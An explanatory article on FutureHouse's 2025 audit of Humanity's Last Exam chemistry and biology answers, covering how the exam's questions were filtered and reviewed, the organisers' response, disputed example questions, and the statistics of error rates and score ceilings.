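# FutureHouse's 2025 audit of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam

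## How the exam's questions were written and checked

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 academic questions for AI systems, in 2025. That July, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflict with published research. The organisers' paper describing the test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gives a lower figure based on a different measure. It estimates that expert reviewers dispute about 18% of the answers in a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions.

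CAIS, founded in 2022, is a research organisation in San Francisco that works on large-scale risks from AI. Scale AI, founded in 2016 and based in the same city, sells data and software for building and evaluating AI systems. FutureHouse, also in San Francisco, is a non-profit laboratory that builds AI systems for scientific research, mainly in biology. Jon Laurent and Andrew White, two of the four people who wrote its July 2025 post criticising the exam, had already helped write LAB-Bench, a 2024 test of language models on biology research.

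CAIS and Scale AI built HLE because strong models all scored near the top on older benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers), so researchers could learn little from comparing their scores. On MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects, leading models scored above 90%. In Scale AI's announcement of the first HLE results, CAIS director Dan Hendrycks pointed to MATH, a set of competition problems he released in 2021. The best model at first scored under 10% on it, and three years later scores had passed 90%. The organisers wanted HLE to be much harder than these tests while keeping its answers short enough for a machine to mark. In the first results, models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly.

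### Submissions and prizes

Nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions. They came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Each submission had to include the question, the answer, a rationale (a written explanation of why the answer is correct), the academic subject, and the author's name and institution. Exact-match questions needed a short answer, such as a number or a name, and multiple-choice questions needed five or more options with the right one marked. About a quarter of the published questions are multiple-choice, and about 14% include an image.

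These answers form the answer key, which a program uses to mark every model's responses. The key's accuracy therefore depends initially on individual authors. The organisers asked for questions that were precise, unambiguous, solvable and hard to look up. Authors could combine published findings in a non-trivial way or draw on unpublished research, in which case a reviewer might have no paper to check the answer against.

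One published ecology question, for example, describes a small paired bone embedded in the tissue near a hummingbird's tail and asks how many paired tendons the bone supports. The answer is a single number, which a program can mark instantly, but a person checking whether the number is right has to consult the anatomical literature or examine a hummingbird.

The organisers offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract good questions. Each of the 50 best questions earned $5,000 and each of the next 500 earned $500, so half the money went to the top 50. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and the organisers ordered those names by the number of questions accepted. Phan and colleagues credit these rewards with drawing in qualified experts. The rewards also gave contributors a reason to submit many questions and to keep adjusting each one until the models failed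 it, though having their name and institution attached to every question gave them some reason to be careful.

### The difficulty filter

Before submitting a question, an author had to test it on four leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions also went to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o then judged each response against the author's answer. An exact-match question qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still qualify if a single model got it right, since that could be a lucky guess.

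Phan and colleagues also describe the multiple-choice rule as requiring the models to do worse, on average, than random guessing. For a text-only question with five options, the two descriptions agree, since one right answer from six models is 17% and guessing would give 20%. They differ slightly for a question with an image, because one right answer from four models is 25%.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. An author whose question failed the filter could revise and resubmit it. The guidelines encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and suggested changing the number of answer choices.

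The filter tests only whether a model's answer differs from the author's, not whether it is wrong. If an author mistakenly enters B when the correct answer is A, a model that answers A is marked wrong, as is one that answers C, so the question looks hard and passes. A question with a wrong key is rejected at this stage only if a model gives the same wrong answer as the author (or, for a multiple-choice question, if two models do). Correctly keyed questions are removed in large numbers because the models can answer many of them. Ambiguous questions can pass for the same reason as mistaken ones, since a model may settle on a defensible reading that the author did not have in mind.

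A worked example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and that all of these passed the filter. The 5% is hypothetical; nobody has published the real rate. There would then be 3,500 questions with wrong keys among the 13,000 survivors, or 27%. In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys before the filter and *r* is the fraction of correctly keyed questions that defeat the models, the share of wrong keys afterwards is

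*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *r*)

provided that every wrong key passes. In the example, 9,500 of the 66,500 correctly keyed attempts survive, so *r* is about 14%, and a small error rate grows more than fivefold. With the same *r*, a starting rate of 2% would become about 12.5%.

The formula also implies that stronger models increase the share of surviving questions with wrong answers. If stronger models had halved the number of surviving questions with correct answers in the example, to 4,750, the same 3,500 mistakes would have made up 42% of the remaining questions.

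The 27% is not an estimate of HLE's error rate, for two reasons. First, the 70,000 are attempts, not distinct questions, and an author who revised one question four times presumably accounts for several of them. If the attempts represented only 35,000 distinct questions, a 5% error rate would give 1,750 wrong keys, or 13% of the questions that passed the filter. Second, human reviewers checked the questions after the filter and could have lowered the share of wrong keys. The 27% is close to FutureHouse's 29% only because of the number chosen for the example.

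### Human review

Scale AI found its reviewers through Outlier, its platform for hiring freelance experts. All of them held a graduate degree in their field, and they chose submissions to review in their own subject. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with a score from 0 to 5 and comments that the author could use to revise the question. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers who had done especially thorough work in the first picked the questions to include. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published a version of the paper in *Nature*, titled *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which reports that there were 6,000 candidates between the two rounds. The organisers drew both the public test and a private set from these candidates, and they hold back the private set to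 detect models that have merely learned the public questions.

According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes, and concentrated instead on whether the question followed the guidelines. In written instructions, the organisers asked first-round reviewers to check that the answer "makes sense as a possible response to the question", but let them skip this if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. They estimated that the average review would take three to five minutes.

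Reviewers could still check for longer, and they could mark a question "Unsure" if they doubted its answer. But HLE's questions are supposed to be hard for experts, so the exemption must have covered a large part of the test, and probably the part where question writers were most likely to make mistakes. The *Nature* version doesn't mention the five minutes and says only that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the full accuracy of each rationale.

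The first-round scores, from "Discard" to "Top-Notch", also concern difficulty, the level of knowledge required and the amount of revision needed. Only the description of "Unsure" mentions doubt about the answer itself. In the second round, a challenging question that at least one model had answered correctly counted as "Borderline", one step below the scores for inclusion. That suits a test meant to be hard, but a model independently reaching the question writer's answer is also some evidence that the answer is right.

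It is understandable that the organisers accepted such short reviews, given the number of questions. With one to three reviews per question, at three to five minutes each, the first round alone would take 650 to 3,250 hours of expert time for 13,000 questions. At an hour per review, which is not long for a research-level biochemistry problem, it would take 13,000 to 39,000 hours.

### Corrections after release

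CAIS and Scale AI published the first version of the exam, with 3,000 questions, in January 2025, and the preprint of the paper appeared the same month. Reviewers had not fully checked every rationale, so about a month after the release the organisers started a bug bounty, which offered the public money for reports of major errors in a question or its answer. The organisers checked each report and consulted the question's author when that seemed appropriate. The terms in Scale AI's announcement let the organisers decide what counted as an error and whether to pay for it, and disqualified anyone who posted a question or an error publicly. The bounty closed on 21 March 2025.

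A bounty of this kind is better suited to finding mistakes that many people can recognise than to checking a chemistry answer that only a few specialists could judge. Checking such an answer might take a specialist an afternoon in the library, with no promise of a reward. The bounty also did not require anyone to look at any particular question.

The organisers also recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full, a kind of check that the five-minute rule had let reviewers skip. When a student flagged an error, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. This check could correct questions in the sample and reveal common types of error, but it could leave wrong answers outside the sample uncorrected.

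The last step removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, so that the exam would test more than retrieval. The organisers compared models with and without web search, using versions of GPT-4o and the Sonar models from the search company Perplexity. If a model gave the question writer's answer only with search, a person examined the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. This also removed some of the questions whose answers had the best support, since a search had led a model to the same answer. The effect on the overall error rate was probably small, but like the difficulty filter, this step favoured answers that nobody could readily confirm.

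The public set had 2,700 questions before the last corrections and removals, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale Labs' web page for the test's scores. The organisers replaced some of the discarded questions from a backup pool and fixed the final dataset at 2,500 on 3 April 2025, three months before FutureHouse published its findings. A September 2025 version of the preprint contains the organisers' reply, and the *Nature* version followed in January 2026. Mathematics is the largest subject in the final test, at 41%, while biology and medicine make up 11% and chemistry 7%. Together, biology, medicine and chemistry have roughly 450 questions, but FutureHouse's text-only audit excluded those with images.

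## How FutureHouse checked the answers and what it found

The dataset that Phan and colleagues released contains 280 questions in biology and medicine and 165 in chemistry. The final version of the exam has 323 text-only questions in these subjects, with 222 in biology and medicine and 101 in chemistry according to *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on an AI system for scientific reasoning. FutureHouse audited questions from this text-only group, or from a slightly different one if it worked from an earlier release.

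FutureHouse builds literature-search agents, AI systems that answer questions by finding and reading scientific papers. Its staff tested one on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and found the questions puzzling. They then worked with biology and chemistry experts to evaluate the answers and the question writers' rationales. FutureHouse reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions had answers that directly conflict with evidence in peer-reviewed papers, and described the margin as a 95% confidence interval. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* says the result came from human review and AI-backed analysis. It calls the answers "incorrect or misleading", which is a stronger claim than FutureHouse's, since a correct answer can conflict with a published paper.

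This account relies on reprinted passages of FutureHouse's post and on press coverage. These sources don't give the number of questions reviewed, the number of experts who looked at each one, or the name of the agent. They also don't say whether the experts saw the agent's findings before forming their own view. Phan and colleagues describe the procedure as close to one in which a single dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question.

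### How a literature-search agent works

FutureHouse had described one of its agents, PaperQA2, in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024). Three of the four people who wrote the audit post also worked on that paper, so the audit probably used PaperQA2 or something similar. In PaperQA2, a language model turns the question into a keyword search and collects candidate papers. Software splits these papers into short passages and ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the question, keeping the top 30 by default. A language model then summarises each passage in relation to the question and scores its relevance. The agent can search again with different keywords, or follow citations to and from a useful paper, before the best summaries go into a final prompt from which a model writes the answer. PaperQA2 used about 14.5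 papers per question in the tests, and a query cost $1 to $3.

The main test had 248 multiple-choice questions, most of them with an answer found in the body of a single paper. PaperQA2 was right on 85% of the questions it chose to answer. People who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science, with about a week and full internet access, were right on 74% of the questions they chose to answer. But PaperQA2 declined to answer 22% of the questions, so it got 66% of the whole set right, about the same as the people's 68%.

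Checking an answer key is a different task, because the agent has to search the literature for anything that contradicts a given statement. Skarlinski and colleagues built a version of the system for this, called ContraCrow. It extracts claims from a paper, searches for evidence against each one, and rates the result from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a contradiction, and 5 means no evidence either way. They first tested it on a set of statements, half known to be true and half known to be false. ContraCrow flagged 7% of the true statements. Its overall accuracy was 73%, so it must have caught only about 53% of the false ones. An audit that relied on such a system alone would miss many wrong answers and flag some correct ones.

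The researchers then ran ContraCrow on 3,180 claims from 93 biology papers, and it flagged about 7% of them. Experts who read its evidence and reasoning agreed with 70% of a sample of 100 flags, and they were no more likely to agree when ContraCrow had given a higher score. In a harder test, experts saw the same passages as ContraCrow but not its reasoning. They agreed with ContraCrow on about 60% of claims and with each other on about 76%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that the system was overconfident. It therefore matters whether FutureHouse's experts judged HLE answers independently or reviewed the agent's reasoning against them, since people seem to agree with the agent more readily when they can read its reasoning.

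Even a real contradiction doesn't show which side is wrong. ContraCrow found a 2010 paper reporting that colorectal cancer patients whose tumours had more of the protein LEF1 tended to live longer. A paper published the next year reported the opposite, and other studies have supported the later finding. An exam question on this subject would conflict with published research whichever answer its author chose. The HLE answers that rest on unpublished research could likewise be right even where they contradict published papers.

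The 29% also depends on whether a conflict with part of a rationale was enough to flag a question. Suppose a rationale makes five claims and each has an independent 7% chance of being flagged, the rate ContraCrow found in ordinary biology papers. The chance of at least one flag is then about 30%, so a rate near 29% would be much less surprising if one disputed supporting claim was enough. But this calculation doesn't justify dismissing the result, because FutureHouse refers to conflicts with the answers, and human experts took part.

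### The margin of error

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For a share *p* found in a simple random sample of *n* questions, the usual margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 29%, a margin of 3.7 points requires about 578 questions, but the whole exam has only 445 biology, medicine and chemistry questions, 323 of them without images. Even if FutureHouse had reviewed all 323, this formula would give a margin of 4.9 points.

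The 3.7 points may be the standard error, which the formula multiplies by 1.96. A standard error of that size fits a sample of about 150 questions. The 95% margin would then be about 7 points, for a range of 22% to 36%.

Another possibility is that FutureHouse adjusted for the small number of questions available. The simple formula assumes the sample is a tiny part of a very large population. When the sample is a large part of a population of size *N*, fewer questions are left unchecked, so statisticians multiply the margin by √((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)), the finite-population correction, where *n* is the sample size. With *N* at 323, a sample of about 207 questions gives a 95% margin of 3.7 points, which matches the reported figure. The same correction would reduce the margin for a sample of 150 from 7 points to about 5.

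FutureHouse lists 149 questions in HLE Bio/Chem Gold, the set that passed the audit's checks, which suggests that the team reviewed 207 questions rather than 150. Removing the 29% with conflicts from 207 questions would leave about 147. If the team had reviewed only 150, about 107 would remain, so roughly 40 of the questions in the set would have to come from outside the sample. This evidence isn't conclusive, because FutureHouse could have excluded questions for other reasons or checked more questions after making its estimate.

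Under either explanation, a substantial minority of the questions had conflicts by FutureHouse's standard. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which questions were sampled, assuming FutureHouse chose them at random. It does not account for mistakes in judging individual questions, which could easily shift the result by more than 3.7 points.

### Three disputed answers

One of FutureHouse's published examples is a question that asks for the beyond-use date of a single-dose ampule after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The beyond-use date is the time after which pharmacists may no longer use a drug, and an ampule is a small sealed container, usually glass, that can't be resealed once opened. The answer key gives one hour, and the question author's rationale cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, the American standard for preparing sterile medicines.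 FutureHouse's team read the standard as applying the one-hour limit to single-dose vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed.

A state pharmacy rule, the Iowa Administrative Code's *Utilization of single-dose and multiple-dose containers* (2007), supports the objection. It allows one hour for single-dose containers opened in air that doesn't meet ISO Class 5, a strict cleanroom grade, and six hours for vials kept in air that does. Pharmacies may not store opened ampules for any length of time. Under this rule, the one-hour limit is wrong for ampules and for vials kept in ISO Class 5 air. The rule is old and is not the Pharmacopeia, but its treatment of ampules matches FutureHouse's reading. The question's author could have applied the one-hour limit to ampules because they are single-dose containers and that limit comes first in the rule.

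FutureHouse suggested that the mistake came instead from a misleading slide in a presentation on the California pharmacy board's website. It noted that AI research tools often give the one-hour answer too, apparently because of that slide. An agent checking this question without human help might well have confirmed the wrong answer.

The case against the snakefly question is weaker. Snakeflies (order Raphidioptera) are predatory insects, and the question asks which of several foods people have recorded the adults eating. The official answer is nectar. The other options include māhoe pollen, karamū leaf tissue and totara aphids, all named after New Zealand plants. According to the rationale, several papers record snakeflies feeding on nectar, and nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, which rules out the local foods.

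FutureHouse could not find those papers. It cited a study that found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar, in the stomachs of snakeflies and related insects. It also cited a review that mentions nectar feeding in some lacewings, which are relatives of snakeflies, but not in snakeflies. FutureHouse concluded that an expert would find the nectar answer widely contradicted.

That conclusion is too strong. The question asks whether anyone has recorded the behaviour, so one reliable observation would make the key correct. Failing to find nectar in some stomachs does not show that no such observation exists, especially as nectar is a liquid and probably harder to detect in a dead insect than pollen grains or pieces of aphid. The evidence FutureHouse cited leaves the answer unsupported, and ContraCrow's scale has a separate score for that. In a test on 42 statements that nobody was known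 to have investigated, ContraCrow gave that score 98% of the time. FutureHouse did have a fair complaint, though. Under HLE's rules for reviewers, a question should have one objectively correct answer, which is hard to show if a specialist can't find the evidence for it.

The question in FutureHouse's third example is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key says oganesson, element 118. Physicists in Russia first produced it in 2002, which is presumably why the question specifies that year. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it and that nobody has measured its properties. According to calculations, it would be a solid, and some chemists argue that it would be too reactive to count as noble.

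Whether the key is right depends on what "noble gas" means. Oganesson can be defended as the answer if the term covers everything in group 18 of the periodic table, but the answer would be radon if the element must actually be a gas or occur naturally. The phrase "in 2002" causes another problem, because an oganesson atom lasts less than a thousandth of a second, so there was probably none on Earth for almost all of that year. FutureHouse also pointed out that published lists of the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave oganesson out. This adds little, since such lists cover naturally occurring gases and the discoverers did not formally announce the element until 2006.

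FutureHouse also called the oganesson question trivia rather than PhD-level research. That is a reasonable criticism of using HLE scores to measure research ability, but it doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. Phan and colleagues explicitly allowed trivia in the exam.

These three questions have different faults. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later revision of the whole exam, distinguishes incorrect answers from ambiguous or underspecified questions, and keeps a separate group for questions that its reviewers could not settle. By those definitions, the ampule question has an incorrect answer and the oganesson question is ambiguous. The snakefly question would probably stay unsettled until someone produced the papers its author had in mind. If FutureHouse counted all three in its 29%, the figure includes some questions whose answers may be right.

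### FutureHouse's explanation and its own interest

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that leading models would fail. In its view, this produced many "gotcha" questions, so contorted that they confused their own authors and the reviewers. It also noted that reviewers did not have to verify a rationale fully if that would take more than five minutes.

The snakefly and oganesson questions fit this explanation well. An expert who knows that snakeflies eat aphids might pick the totara aphids unless they recognise the New Zealand name. The oganesson question relies on a technicality about what counts as a noble gas on Earth. But the ampule question is a plain one about professional practice, and its author seems to have misread a standard. The difficulty filter could still have helped it into the exam if the models answered "immediately". The incentive and the filter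 are separate causes, and three examples can't show how much each contributed. Comparing error rates among questions written before and after their authors saw the models' answers would help to separate their effects.

FutureHouse had an interest in the result. It had tested its own agent on these questions, and a faulty answer key would make a disappointing score easier to excuse. It also publishes competing tests, including LAB-Bench and BixBench. Finally, it judged answers by whether they agreed with published papers, and its agents are designed to give answers that do. That standard could favour questions that suit such agents over questions that depend on calculation or unpublished work.

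The objections could still be right despite this. Running an agent on the exam and looking into its failures is a sensible way to find bad questions. Anyone can check the ampule objection against the pharmacy rules, but the 29% figure is harder for outsiders to check because it depends on many individual judgments by a team that FutureHouse chose.

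## How the organisers responded and how disagreement is counted

CAIS and Scale AI replied to FutureHouse in the September 2025 version of their preprint, and again in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of January 2026. Both versions give the same estimates of expert disagreement: 15.4% for the whole public exam, about 18% for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and 25% for that subset if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. The organisers consider this last method and its result close to FutureHouse's.

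In their reply, the organisers don't deny that HLE contains errors. A disagreement rate of 15.4% would mean about 385 disputed answers among the 2,500 questions. The organisers say their arguments explain why audits like FutureHouse's are difficult and are meant to help people find more mistakes. They also promise a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

The organisers also say that experts disagree more often about health and medicine. Their figures support this only weakly, since 15.4% and 18% are close. If both figures are right, the rate for the rest of the exam, half of which is mathematics, would be about 15%. So by their measure, FutureHouse had not picked an unusually bad part of the exam.

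### Where the 15.4% comes from

The organisers audited the exam in two rounds. They used the first to find common kinds of imprecise question, such as those that were open-ended, had answers that depended on rounded numbers, or came from authors with low acceptance rates. They then removed or revised similar questions and audited a new sample, which gave the final estimate of 15.4%. A new sample was the right choice because repairing the first would have made it look better than the rest of the exam.

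The September preprint describes each round as an audit of 300 questions by "expert reviewers", while the *Nature* version describes an audit of 200 questions by students from top American universities. A simple count can't give exactly 15.4% with either sample size, since 31 out of 200 is 15.5% and 46 out of 300 is 15.3%. The organisers may have dropped some questions or weighted the results by subject. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points with 200 questions and about 4 with 300.

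The estimate of how many answers are wrong could be too low if the auditors lacked specialist knowledge. Some HLE questions depend on years of work in a narrow field, and a student may not know enough to dispute a wrong answer to one of them, even after working through it in full.

The organisers also don't define "disagreement" in the *Nature* version, so it is unclear what the 15.4% measures. If every discussion of a flagged error ended in agreement, as they report, the figure can't be the share of questions on which people still disagreed. It could be the share that an auditor initially disputed, which would include false alarms, or the share that everyone finally accepted was faulty, which would be an error rate. For the biology, chemistry and health subset, the organisers describe a peer review with several reviewers and a reply from the author, so the 18% there is most naturally read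 as the share of questions still disputed after that review.

The organisers probably collected the data for the 15.4% disagreement rate before FutureHouse published its audit, since they date both rounds to "before release". They could mean the release of the first 3,000 questions in January 2025 or of the final 2,500 in April. If they mean January, both rounds came before the bug bounty and the removal of searchable questions, which may have changed the rate. The dataset appendix in an early 2025 version of the preprint covers submissions, human review and subjects but gives no disagreement rate, so the organisers added the figure later. It isn't clear whether they did so before or after FutureHouse's post in July.

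The organisers also changed the benchmarks they used for comparison. In the September preprint, they called the 18% disagreement rate typical of "challenging, expert-grade" benchmarks. In the *Nature* version, they compare the 15.4% rate with "well-known" benchmarks, citing Natural Questions, VQA, CoQA and SNLI. These four test general language or image understanding, for example by asking questions about a photograph. People can often describe a photograph in several acceptable ways, so they may disagree without anyone being wrong. HLE's questions were supposed to have one objectively correct answer, so a similar rate of disagreement is a more serious fault there.

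The abstract of the *Nature* version still describes every question as having a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", although the paper's methods section reports the 15.4%.

### How the counting rule changes the result

The difference between 18% and 25% comes from the rule for combining reviewers' opinions. To see how much such a rule can matter, suppose that an exam has 2,000 answers, of which 300 (15%) are wrong. Each reviewer works independently, catches 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly objects to 10% of the correct ones.

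A single reviewer would flag 20.5% of the exam's answers, 240 of them wrong and 170 correct. Two reviewers would both miss a wrong answer only 4% of the time (20% of 20%), but they would both accept a correct one only 81% of the time (90% of 90%). The table gives the results for four rules.

| Rule for flagging a question | Wrong answers flagged (of 300) | Correct answers flagged (of 1,700) | Share of exam flagged |
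|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer objects | 240 | 170 | 20.5% |
| Either of two reviewers objects | 288 | 323 | 30.6% |
| Both of two reviewers object | 192 | 17 | 10.5% |
| At least two of three object | 269 | 48 | 15.8% |

Equally good reviewers can thus produce a rate of 10.5% or 30.6% on the same exam, depending on whether both must flag a question or only one. When one flag is enough, more than half of the flagged answers are correct. When both must object, nearly all the flags are justified, but the reviewers miss 108 of the 300 wrong answers. A lower figure is therefore not necessarily more accurate. With these numbers, a majority of three comes closest to the true 15%, partly because it misses nearly as many wrong answers as it flags correct ones.

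These results depend on the reviewers making mistakes independently. Adding reviewers helps much less if they all rely on the same misleading source. This could happen with the ampule question, because AI research tools often repeat the one-hour answer. Two reviewers who trusted such a tool would both accept it.

The organisers first argue that a fair audit needs several experts and a reply from the question's author. They report several cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. This is a good argument, and it applies to the snakefly question, which a single paper recording the insects feeding on nectar would settle.

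But according to the organisers' figures, about 72% of the questions to which at least one reviewer objected were still in dispute at the end. The other reviewers and the author therefore usually could not dispel one expert's objection. The process may even have dispelled some valid objections, if reviewers deferred to an author who seemed to know the subject better.

The organisers had also accepted questions on much weaker evidence than they now recommend for disputing them. It makes sense to hear from a question's author before declaring the answer wrong, but if defending an answer takes several specialists and an old paper, it should have had that support when it entered the exam. Adding the paper to the rationale would also save the next auditor from searching for it again.

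### Unpublished experience and plausible options

The organisers' second argument is that a literature search is a poor way to check questions based on their writers' own experiments. HLE includes such questions to test knowledge that is not readily available on the internet. For instance, a chemist might know that a published procedure regularly fails under conditions that nobody has written up. An auditor who relied on the published procedure would mark the chemist's correct answer as wrong.

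Unpublished experience explains missing evidence better than it explains contradictory evidence. If nobody has published on a subject, a search should find nothing, but FutureHouse reported answers that conflict directly with published papers. Unpublished experience can account for such a conflict only if the papers are wrong or don't apply to the case in the question. That does happen, but the question writer then has more to prove than someone reporting a result that no paper has addressed.

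None of FutureHouse's three published examples depends on an unpublished experiment, so none fits the argument. Other questions in the 29% may well depend on laboratory work, but the organisers don't estimate how many.

The organisers also acknowledge that the knowledge behind some answers is often difficult to verify through literature searches or external reviewers. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract's "easily verifiable", unless the phrase means only that a program can easily compare a model's answer with the key. It also limits what the 18% disagreement rate can show about these questions. When the only evidence is the question's author's memory of an experiment, a reviewer who withdraws an objection has accepted the author's word, and the disagreement rate falls without anyone having confirmed the answer. Question authors could reduce the problem by attaching their data or a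 description of the experiment to the rationale.

The third argument is that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. According to the *Nature* version, some outside reviewers didn't realise this and looked for sources to support an open-ended answer instead of comparing the choices.

In the snakefly question, for example, FutureHouse's objection that it could find no good source for nectar feeding matters less because the question is multiple choice. Snakeflies don't live in New Zealand, which counts against most of the other options, so nectar is a sensible choice even without a paper to support it. The reasoning in the rationale is a little too strong, since the *Encyclopedia of Insects* records that people once introduced snakeflies to New Zealand, but they failed to become established there and nectar is still the best option.

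However, the question asks about recorded behaviour, so a test-taker who reads it literally will look for a record, as FutureHouse did. If the author wanted the best available choice, the question could have asked for it. The most plausible option may also be only the least bad one listed, rather than objectively correct, and experts can reasonably rank weak options differently.

The argument also applies to only part of FutureHouse's result. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice. If the share was similar in FutureHouse's sample and the conflicts were spread evenly, multiple-choice questions would account for about 7 of the 29 percentage points. The other 22 would remain even if FutureHouse had misjudged every multiple-choice conflict. The multiple-choice share in biology and chemistry could be higher, but the ampule and oganesson questions, as FutureHouse presented them, have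 no options to compare.

### What each measure leaves out

FutureHouse's literature conflict rate and the organisers' expert disagreement rate can differ even if neither team makes a mistake. Literature conflict depends on what researchers have published, so it can flag some correct answers and miss wrong answers that no paper addresses. For example, if a chemist makes an arithmetic mistake in a problem about an invented mixture, probably no paper gives the right number for that mixture. A reviewer who did the calculation would find the mistake.

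Expert disagreement depends on who the reviewers are and what they know. Reviewers can reject correct answers they don't understand, and they miss wrong answers they all believe. They can also object to an ambiguous question that contradicts no published work. Neither expert disagreement nor conflict with published work is simply a stricter version of the other, and neither is an error rate, although FutureHouse encouraged that reading by calling about 30% of the answers "likely wrong" in its title.

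The two teams may also have reviewed different questions. FutureHouse excluded questions with images, and the organisers don't say whether they did the same. The organisers credit FutureHouse with proposing the subset, but don't say how many questions they reviewed or how many experts read each one. Without the number of questions, readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 18% or the 25%.

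An assumed sample size gives a rough idea. If the organisers reviewed 150 questions chosen at random, the 95% margin would be about 6 points for the 18% and 7 points for the 25%. For two independent samples, the margin for the difference between the results is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Taking FutureHouse's 3.7 points as a 95% margin, this gives

√(3.7² + 6.1²) ≈ 7.1 points for the comparison with 18%

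√(3.7² + 6.9²) ≈ 7.8 points for the comparison with 25%

Chance could easily produce the 4-point gap between 25% and 29%, but not the 11-point gap between 18% and 29%. This holds even if FutureHouse's 3.7 points was really a standard error, which would raise the margin for the larger gap to about 9.5 points. If the two teams reviewed many of the same questions, chance would explain even less of the gap. Under FutureHouse's stated margin, chance alone would be a reasonable explanation for the 11-point gap only if the organisers' sample was around 50 questions or smaller.

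The counting rule could explain most of the remaining gap. If FutureHouse's objections had survived further review at the organisers' rate of 72%, its 29% would have fallen to about 21%, only 3 points above the organisers' estimate. The comparison is rough because an objection based on a published paper may be harder to dispel than one based on a reviewer's opinion. But it suggests that the teams disagree less about the quality of the questions than 18% and 29% imply. Even at 18%, experts still disputed nearly one in five answers in these subjects after hearing from other reviewers and the question's author.

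Similar percentages wouldn't show that the teams objected to the same questions. In a set of 300, 18% is 54 questions and 29% is 87, and anywhere from none to all of the 54 could be among the 87. FutureHouse has published the questions that passed its checks, so the organisers could show how far the two reviews overlap by listing the questions their own experts disputed.

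## How a faulty answer key changes scores and how it can be repaired

A test-taker who answers every HLE question correctly still loses a mark wherever the answer key is wrong. If a share *w* of the keys is wrong, that test-taker's score is

1 − *w*

A model that answers every question correctly still loses marks where the answer key is wrong, so errors in the key put a ceiling on its score. Using the organisers' estimate that 15.4% of answers in the whole exam are disputed, the ceiling is 84.6%, or 2,115 of the 2,500 questions. In biology and chemistry, it is 82% using the organisers' estimate of 18% and 71% using FutureHouse's 29%. These figures are rough because they assume that every disputed answer is wrong and every undisputed one is right.

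A real model makes mistakes of its own, and it sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key. If *t* is the share of correctly keyed questions it gets right, and *g* is the share of wrongly keyed questions on which it matches the key, then

score = (1 − *w*) × *t* + *w* × *g*

If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and a model never matches them, a model that can answer 10% of the questions scores 8.5%, a loss of 1.5 points, while one that can answer 90% scores 76%, a loss of 14 points. Wrong keys therefore made little difference to scores when HLE came out, because models got fewer than 10% of the questions right, but they matter more as models improve.

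### Current scores and the ceiling

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, tests them on the 2,158 text-only questions in HLE. In late August 2026, the top score on its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was 55.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Models that can search the web or run code have scored similarly. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 54.0% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, but both scores are from April 2026 and newer models may well do better.

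These scores are far below 84.6%, so they don't conflict with the organisers' estimate that 15.4% of the keys are wrong. They are also below 71%, although that ceiling applies only to biology and chemistry. If the organisers' estimate is right and Claude Fable 5 never matched a wrong key, it got about 66% of the correctly keyed questions right.

If a model scored above the ceiling, the simplest explanation would be that reviewers had overestimated the number of wrong answers in the key. Some of the answers they disputed would be right, as the snakefly answer may be.

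The model might also have learned the answers, since the questions and the key are public. A model that did much better on the public questions than on equally hard ones from the organisers' private set would probably have memorised some of the key. Web search makes the problem worse, because a model can find a copy of the exam while taking it.

Finally, the model might make the same mistakes as the question writers. For example, AI research tools often repeat the one-hour answer to the ampule question and get a mark because it matches the key. The difficulty filter removed many questions of this kind, but only those on which 2024 models gave the same answer as the question writer.

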